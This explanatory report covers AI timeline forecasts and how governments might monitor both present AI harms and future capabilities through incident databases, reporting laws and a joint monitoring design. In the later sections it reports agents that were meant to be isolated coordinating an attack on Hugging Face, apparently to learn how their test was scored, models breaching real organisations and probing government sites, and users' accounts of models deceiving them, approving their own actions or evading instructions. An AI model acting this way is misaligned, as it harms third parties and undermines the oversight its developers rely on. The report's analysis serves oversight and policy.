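| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its ability to choose promising research) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
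| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that show a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Keep only those that also show a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

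The methods give similar dates, but they are far from independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic and the two filtered simulations assume the 1.7-fold figure. If the overall acceleration were instead 1.3-fold, which would not have surprised METR, AI's effect would be only about 1.2-fold and the model would need much less revision.

How far to revise a forecast depends on how often METR's method would find a large effect that wasn't there. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the effect is real and thinks METR would detect a real one 80% of the time. If METR would report an effect in 10% of cases where none existed, the forecaster should raise the estimate to 25%. If that false-alarm rate were only 2%, the estimate should rise to 63%. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which rate is closer to the truth. The original 4% may also have been wrong.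 Lifland and colleagues looked for flaws in their model that could explain the surprise, but reached no strong conclusions.

Several other people gave short timelines after the report. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi. Mother Jones describes such near-term fears as unusual even among people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

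Zvi puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months. Others had clearly expected less. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

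### Panels, platforms and what they mean by AGI

Large panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their median without that condition would be later than 2050.

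On Metaculus, a platform where anyone can submit a forecast, the combined predictions in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The definitions behind all these dates differ a good deal:

| Milestone | Requirement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SAR (AI Futures Project) | Replaces all human AI researchers at a company | Probably in 2027 |
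| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Passes harder tests, including one of robotics | October 2032 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

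The two Metaculus questions attract similar numbers of forecasters, but their dates are four years apart. Much of that difference presumably comes from their definitions. Different definitions could also partly explain a gap between an SAR in 2027 and AGI in 2050, since an AI that can replace AI researchers might still do legal work poorly.

But TED-AI requires at least as much skill as the institute's AGI, and the AI Futures forecasters think it may well arrive more than 20 years before the panel's median. The institute's definition is stricter because it covers "every" occupation, and its question also requires most panellists to agree. These differences might explain a few years of the gap. The survey also came before METR's report, but moving the panel's median three years earlier, as Lifland did with his SAR forecast, would still leave it at 2047.

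Most of the remaining gap appears to be a real disagreement about feedback. The AI Futures Project expects a system that can do all AI research (SAR) to produce successors that can do nearly everything else (TED-AI) soon afterwards, so its dates for the two are close together. Someone who expects each occupation to need its own data and years of trial and error would put decades between them.

AI forecasts can't yet settle the dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened, it did significantly worse. The question of when an SAR will arrive if nobody slows down is conditional.

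### How good have the forecasts been?

AI 2027 made unusually specific predictions, so people can compare them with events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that nearly everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, though it noted that these were the easiest predictions to check. By February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in August it raised this to between 70% and 90%. At 80% of the predicted pace, a development due two years after the scenario began would arrive six months late.

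A single grade for the whole scenario hides the measure that matters most to its argument, the speed-up from AI. The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The project itself estimated that the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, although the companies' revenue had reached 80% of its predicted level. An AI Futures author replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. After METR's report, AI Futures calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Moving from far behind to ahead in nine months would be remarkable, and part of the change may come from measuring the speed-up in different ways.

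The forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions. The model's revision in December 2025 moved them later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is reasonable, and there is no reason to expect every change to go the same way.

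A better test is whether the old ranges were wide enough to include the new estimates. Lifland's range did badly on this test. In August, he gave only a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, but three months later he thought an SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Either his August range was too narrow or he gave too much weight to one report.

Panels may also have underestimated the pace of progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect benchmark scores to rise faster than the panel predicts, but a weaker reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, because its members may have been right that high scores don't quickly lead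 to AI replacing professionals.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author was sceptical. AI systems have since produced impressive mathematics, but METR found that AI was still doing little research entirely on its own at Anthropic in October 2026, so the forecast will probably prove too early.

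### What to look for in 2027

Some of the disagreement should be easier to resolve within a year. If Epoch AI's index keeps rising by 15 points a year from GPT-6 Astra's 166, the best model will score about 181 in September 2027. If the whole industry doubles its pace, the score will be about 196. A point may not represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the index, but a score near 181 would be hard to reconcile with a rapidly strengthening feedback loop across the industry.

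Comparing companies would help to explain Anthropic's acceleration. If OpenAI also speeds up once its agents do as much of its research as Anthropic's do, AI assistance becomes a more likely cause. If Anthropic instead slows to its rivals' pace, it was probably catching up. If a company's budget stopped growing, continued acceleration would count against Imas and Garicano's explanation, and a slowdown would support it.

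Performance on real work can be used to check benchmark trends. OpenAI's agents had a 50% time horizon of roughly 2 hours 13 minutes on internal research tasks in October 2026. If that horizon kept doubling about every five months, it would reach nearly 12 hours by October 2027. A horizon of 3 or 4 hours by then, on a similar mix of tasks, would strongly support Naam's view that practical ability is growing more slowly than test scores.

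The fastest forecasts can be tested even sooner, because the simulations that match METR's November estimate have a median SAR date of February 2027. If leading companies still depend on human researchers to choose and direct most projects in summer 2027, the forecasters should give those simulations less weight, though an SAR by December would still be possible.

A deliberate slowdown would complicate all these comparisons, because the AI Futures forecasts assume there won't be one. If companies paused training for six months and no SAR appeared in 2027, supporters and critics of the forecasts could both claim to have been right. Forecasters could reduce this problem by publishing predictions now that are tied to training compute as well as to dates.

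## Tracking present harms and future capabilities together

Forecasters are still debating what AI will be able to do by 2027, but fraudsters already use cloned voices to steal people's savings, and police have arrested people because of false facial-recognition matches. Governments have limited money and staff for monitoring AI, which they must divide between recording present harms and testing for future capabilities. Some people think the two tasks compete, while others think one monitoring system could serve both.

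### The case for putting present harms first

A minister who spends time on superintelligence has less time to deal with hiring software that already discriminates against applicants. In an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *WHO and artificial intelligence* summarises a related complaint, that dramatic accounts of AI are speculative, hide political motives and distract from current harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihoods are at stake, associates the focus on extinction with wealthy countries, and notes that misinformation has already done damage in Kenya and elsewhere.

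If the future danger is also remote, even a little effort diverted to it is wasted. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examines each step in the usual argument that AI poses an extinction risk, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to a system with lethally misaligned aims.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this case in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts on one of three topics: AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

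The catastrophic headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than a catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

In the one result that pointed the other way, readers of the catastrophic headlines in the second experiment rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (P = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. Its P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the experiment does not support a drop as large as 0.42.

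These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Critics worry at least as much about ministers, funders and newspapers, whose time is limited. A regulator has to divide its staff between present harms and extinction risk, whereas a survey respondent can rate both at 9 out of 10. There is little support for the claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms, but the claim that it diverts resources from them is still largely untested. Researchers could test it by tracking how grants, staff and parliamentary time have moved between the two subjects since 2022.

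People who worry about future AI systems may have reason to talk about present ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Why a record of past harms is not enough

A record of harms contains only what has already happened, so it is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose four years pass without an AI catastrophe. That would be 96% likely if the yearly chance were 1%, and still 66% likely if it were 10%, so the record barely helps distinguish between two risks that differ tenfold. It is even less informative if the systems change, because models from 2026 can do things that models from 2023 could not.

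Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases of lost control over AI, people might be unable to detect the event, trace its cause or recover from it. A government that waited for such cases to appear in its statistics would learn of the danger too late to act. This is the best reason to test for capabilities in advance, although these tests have the same weaknesses as other capability tests.

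### The case for one system

Tracking present harms and tracking future capabilities require many of the same things, including access to companies' records, people who can investigate an AI system's behaviour, and a way to share findings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, argues that managing today's harms builds knowledge that people will need before greater risks arrive. Its model for shared incident reporting is aviation, where competing manufacturers pool accident data.

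Gilardi takes a similar view of the public debate, telling the University of Zurich that it "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" But tracking present harms and tracking future capabilities overlap only partly. A government that investigates an AI-assisted cyberattack learns a good deal about what more capable agents might do. It learns much less about that from investigating biased hiring software, but the applicants still need the investigation. If governments judged every case in a joint system by its lessons for the future, they would neglect these applicants.

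### Counting incidents

Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly from the news, to the AI Incident Database, and editors turn them into numbered incidents. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) gives totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* gives 346 for 2025 from the same database. The two 2025 totals could both be correct because the database keeps updating its figures for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes.

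The editors' interests affect the counts too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in the roundup for November to January. Some of the 148 are older cases that Atherton found by searching Kosovo's local news. Of the 25 incidents that involve political influence, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search also shows how many incidents people miss when they read only international news.

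The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then labels an event an incident if AI contributed to harm, or a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. Under the definition quoted by beSpacific, harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

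The automatic labels are broad. The hazards listed in OECD's *AIM* (2025) include a bank chief's speech about job losses and an argument over whether AI will make the price of Bitcoin fall. One entry combines the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. The explanation for its label is about posts the agents made on other websites, not the break-in or the lawsuit.

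Other trackers look for misbehaving AI. The Loss of Control Observatory, set up with funding from AISI, collects posts on X in which users describe AI systems deceiving them or evading instructions. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* reports that the observatory recorded over 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. In some, a model imitated its user's writing to give itself an approval that only a person was supposed to give. In another, an agent tried to get its user into a gym class by removing someone from the waiting list. Most of the posts came from programmers, and most cases did no serious harm.

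Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of a far larger number of agent incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* describes a new register that merges seven collections. These sources count very different things:

| Source | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
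| AI Incident Database | 362 in 2025 | Events that editors accepted from submitted reports |
| OECD monitor | 435 in one month at the start of 2026 | Events that software found in the news |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Over 300 in July 2026 | Cases that users described on X |
| Axios, relayed by Marcus | Tens of thousands by September 2026 | Security incidents involving companies' agents |
| Merged register | 25,824 at its launch | Records, several of which may describe one event |

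Researchers can use two overlapping lists of incidents to estimate how many are missing from both. If one list has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear on both, the second list includes 20% of the incidents on the first. If it includes the same share of all incidents, there are about 1,000 in total. But this works only if an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Two lists that depend on the same newspapers will overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low.

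Surveys can find harms that news coverage misses. Suppose 50 people in a random sample of 5,000 adults say that a cloned voice tricked them out of money in the past year. In a country with 50 million adults, that would suggest 500,000 victims, give or take 140,000. But victims can't always tell whether the voice was artificial. Mandatory reports also avoid some of the gaps in news coverage. For example, US road-safety regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and investigators can compare the crashes with the miles driven.

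### From counts to rates

A rising count doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. If reported incidents double while use quadruples, the reported rate halves. The true rate also halves if people report the same share of incidents as before, but that share can change:

| | Tasks | Reported incidents | Share reported | All incidents | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
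| First year | 100 million | 200 | 20% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Second year, reporting unchanged | 400 million | 400 | 20% | 2,000 | 5 |
| Second year, share reported halves | 400 million | 400 | 10% | 4,000 | 10 |
| Second year, share reported falls to a quarter | 400 million | 400 | 5% | 8,000 | 20 |

The same 400 reports could mean that AI became twice as safe, stayed the same or became twice as dangerous, depending on how the share of incidents that get reported has changed. That share might fall because journalists lose interest in familiar scams, or rise because a new law requires companies to report.

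The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Use probably grew faster, which would mean that the rate of reported incidents per use fell. Casper and Mindermann say that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year, although this covers a later period and revenue is only a rough guide to use. Even with a lower rate, there could be more victims. A victim-support service therefore needs to know the total, while a person deciding whether to use an agent needs to know the rate.

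The right denominator for an incident rate depends on the harm. Robotaxi incidents can be measured per mile and agent incidents per completed task, but no one can count all the images that fraudsters make with downloaded models. Voice&Data reports that deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice, featured in 179 of the 346 incidents it examined. The largest group of incidents in the database may therefore never have a reliable rate.

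### When the cause is disputed

Incident records also work badly for harms that build up gradually. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a scale for rating the severity of each incident in the database across 13 kinds of harm. A language model assigns the ratings, which match experts' ratings about as often as two experts' ratings match each other. Because the scale rates single incidents, it doesn't capture diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* finds no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year.

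Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI caused the gap, the gap is both a large present harm to people starting their careers and evidence that AI can do some of the work of junior staff outside a test.

But AI may not be the only cause. Programming is one of the jobs most exposed to AI, but technology companies also cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates were rising at the same time. The researchers' original 2025 study controlled for anything that affected a whole firm equally. This makes those other causes less likely but doesn't rule them out, because a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring junior programmers before it cuts other staff.

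Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would give better evidence. If the gap opened soon after each firm adopted AI, regardless of the year, interest rates would be unlikely to explain it. A monitoring system therefore needs employment data linked to data on AI use, and news stories are not a substitute.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Several events in the summer of 2026 caused or nearly caused harm and also showed some of what agents could do. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

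The attack showed that large numbers of agents could coordinate without anyone asking them to. Even a perfectly accurate METR time horizon could not have predicted this, because the tasks behind it never require an agent to cooperate with other agents. The attack also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

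Anthropic had a similar failure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations because the company had misconfigured the tests. The incidents dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. Cyber benchmarks normally use simulated targets, so they do not establish whether a model could defeat a working organisation's defences. The breaches showed that models could do so in three cases, but they are weaker evidence of what the models would choose to do, since a model in a cybersecurity exercise may treat every target as part of it.

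The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites that summer, including the Medicare portal. Probing a site doesn't necessarily damage it, so this is better described as a near miss than as a proven harm. The incident is important because a sealed benchmark that contains no public services can measure whether an agent finishes a task, but not whether it would leave such services alone.

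One event can show that agents are able to do something, but it is weak evidence of how often they do it. The tens of thousands of incidents in the Axios report would be rare if they came from a billion agent sessions, but if they came from a million, at least one session in a hundred would have gone wrong. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without the number of sessions.

### Grading the evidence

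An incident is hard to compare with an experiment, and a government has to weigh both. The review by Uuk and colleagues offers a way to do this. They examined eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability of an AI system to copy itself elsewhere. Three of them independently scored each study on three questions and settled disagreements by majority vote:

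| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Construct | Does the study measure the property it claims to measure? |
| Content | Does it cover all the important parts of that property? |
| External | Would the result hold outside the experiment? |

The possible scores are "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". A study with any "insufficient" score counts as speculative. A study that supports the risk counts as highly plausible evidence if most of its scores are "reasonable", and as weakly plausible evidence if most are "proceed with caution". The labels for evidence against the risk work the same way.

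Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible and none highly plausible. Strategic deception had the most evidence, with four weakly plausible assessments, two speculative ones and one against it. The researchers rated self-copying speculative because the only two studies had conflicting results. These labels describe the quality of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean that a loss of control is unlikely.

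No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. For the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never achieve that score, because it could require letting an AI system try the dangerous act in the real world. Incidents can supply some of the missing evidence. A grader might rate the Hugging Face attack "reasonable" for external validity, since the target was real. It might deserve only "proceed with caution" on the other two questions, because the agents' aims are uncertain and one attack covers only a small part of losing control. Under the review's rules, the attack would then be weakly plausible evidence, like the better experiments, but with different weaknesses.

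Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that, under their method, one poor score gives a study with a striking positive result the same label as a study that found nothing. They also chose studies partly for how influential the studies were, which favours dramatic findings. All three scorers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI. But Uuk and colleagues published their scoring rules, so sceptics can rescore the same studies and show exactly where they disagree.

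### Legal duties to report

Several governments now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents:

| Law | In effect from | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 (enforceable from August 2026) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
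| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice, which gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It also lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. For high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, the EU has postponed developers' duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

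Under reporting laws, a company can report only what it has noticed and chosen to classify as an incident. The audits that Illinois provides for could address this weakness, since an auditor who examined a sample of agent logs could estimate how many incidents the company had missed.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter as much as the deadlines. California's law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries and began in a test, but the test was of cyber skill, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether California requires a report. In the EU, the same attack might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be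 reported within five days.

### A design for joint monitoring

A joint system would start with one definition of an incident and one form that every regulator accepts. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside firm's computers. The developer would report what happened, who was harmed, which model and tools the agent used, how closely a person was supervising it and how the developer found out. One team would use the report to help the firm and update the harm statistics, and another would use it to judge whether the agent had shown a new ability.

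OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues for common definitions and reporting. The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards is useful because capability testers need to know about near misses that a victims' service would ignore. But the hazard category should cover only events involving an actual AI system, since speeches about risk would fill the record without adding evidence.

Developers would also report usage each quarter, such as the number of agent sessions for each broad kind of work. Regulators could then calculate incident rates and see whether incidents were growing faster than use. They could publish the usage figures as ranges to protect commercial secrets.

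When an incident revealed an ability that existing tests didn't cover, the capability team would commission a test for it. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, it could have tested whether many agents would coordinate in a sealed environment without being told to. The team would need to keep part of its budget for abilities that have not yet caused an incident, so that it doesn't only test for those that have.

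Thresholds fixed in advance would then determine when the regulator had to open a review, much as companies' own thresholds trigger safeguards. Suppose a regulator normally expects four serious agent incidents a quarter at the current level of use, and opens a review when there are nine or more. If incidents occur independently, chance alone would trigger a review in about 2% of quarters. But if the underlying rate doubled to eight, the threshold would trigger a review in only 41% of quarters. Lowering the threshold to seven would raise that to 69%, but it would also cause false alarms in 11% of quarters when the rate had not changed.

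Thresholds based on counts cannot handle a danger that may occur only once, so the regulator should also open a review after a single event of a new and serious kind, such as an agent copying itself to outside computers. A high score on a capability test should also trigger a review, even if no one has been harmed.

Finally, the two tasks need separate budgets. Otherwise, a dramatic agent incident would tempt a regulator to move its fraud investigators to AI security for months, and a wave of scams could pull staff away from testing new models. The teams could share the form, the usage data and the computer systems but keep separate staff. This would answer the critics' point about scarcity more directly than any evidence about public opinion.

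### How the Singapore Consensus compares

Casper and Mindermann recommend several of the same things, including shared incident reports, data on how people use AI, and tests in which many agents work together. Their monitoring plan is otherwise much broader. They want researchers to study how to track who uses large amounts of computing power, trace AI-generated content and harmful models to their origins, and give agents identities that others can check.

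They also pay more attention to how developers use their strongest models inside their own companies, where those models are used first and without outside oversight. They suggest secure systems that would let authorities learn about such use once it meets a legal threshold. The Hugging Face attack supports this emphasis because it came from a company's internal test, not from a customer. If a joint system covered only released products, the people running it would have learned of the attack from the victim.

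The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda and doesn't specify how a government should divide its money. Its contributors did not all agree on which research should come first. Separate budgets for tracking present harms and future capabilities would protect both from that disagreement, though someone would still have to decide how large each should be.

### What it would cost

Most of the expense would come from investigating reports. If companies submitted 30,000 agent incidents in a year and each took half an hour to assess, the work would take 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half years for one full-time employee. Serious cases would take far longer. Automatic sorting would reduce the work, but it can make mistakes like the one in the OECD's entry on Hugging Face.

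Collecting usage data would reduce privacy somewhat. Counting sessions reveals little about individuals, but classifying them by purpose requires a person or program to examine what people asked for. Casper and Mindermann consider monitoring users important for finding both criminals and vulnerable people. They warn, however, that it can obstruct legitimate safety testing and that determined attackers can evade it by using several accounts. Models that people download and run themselves produce no central usage data, and Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

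Stricter duties could also make the records worse. A company that expects a fine for every report has a reason to define incidents narrowly or avoid looking for them. Regulators could punish concealment more heavily than the incidents and use audits to make concealment risky. The companies with the best monitoring would then appear to have the most incidents, and regulators would have to explain why to the public.
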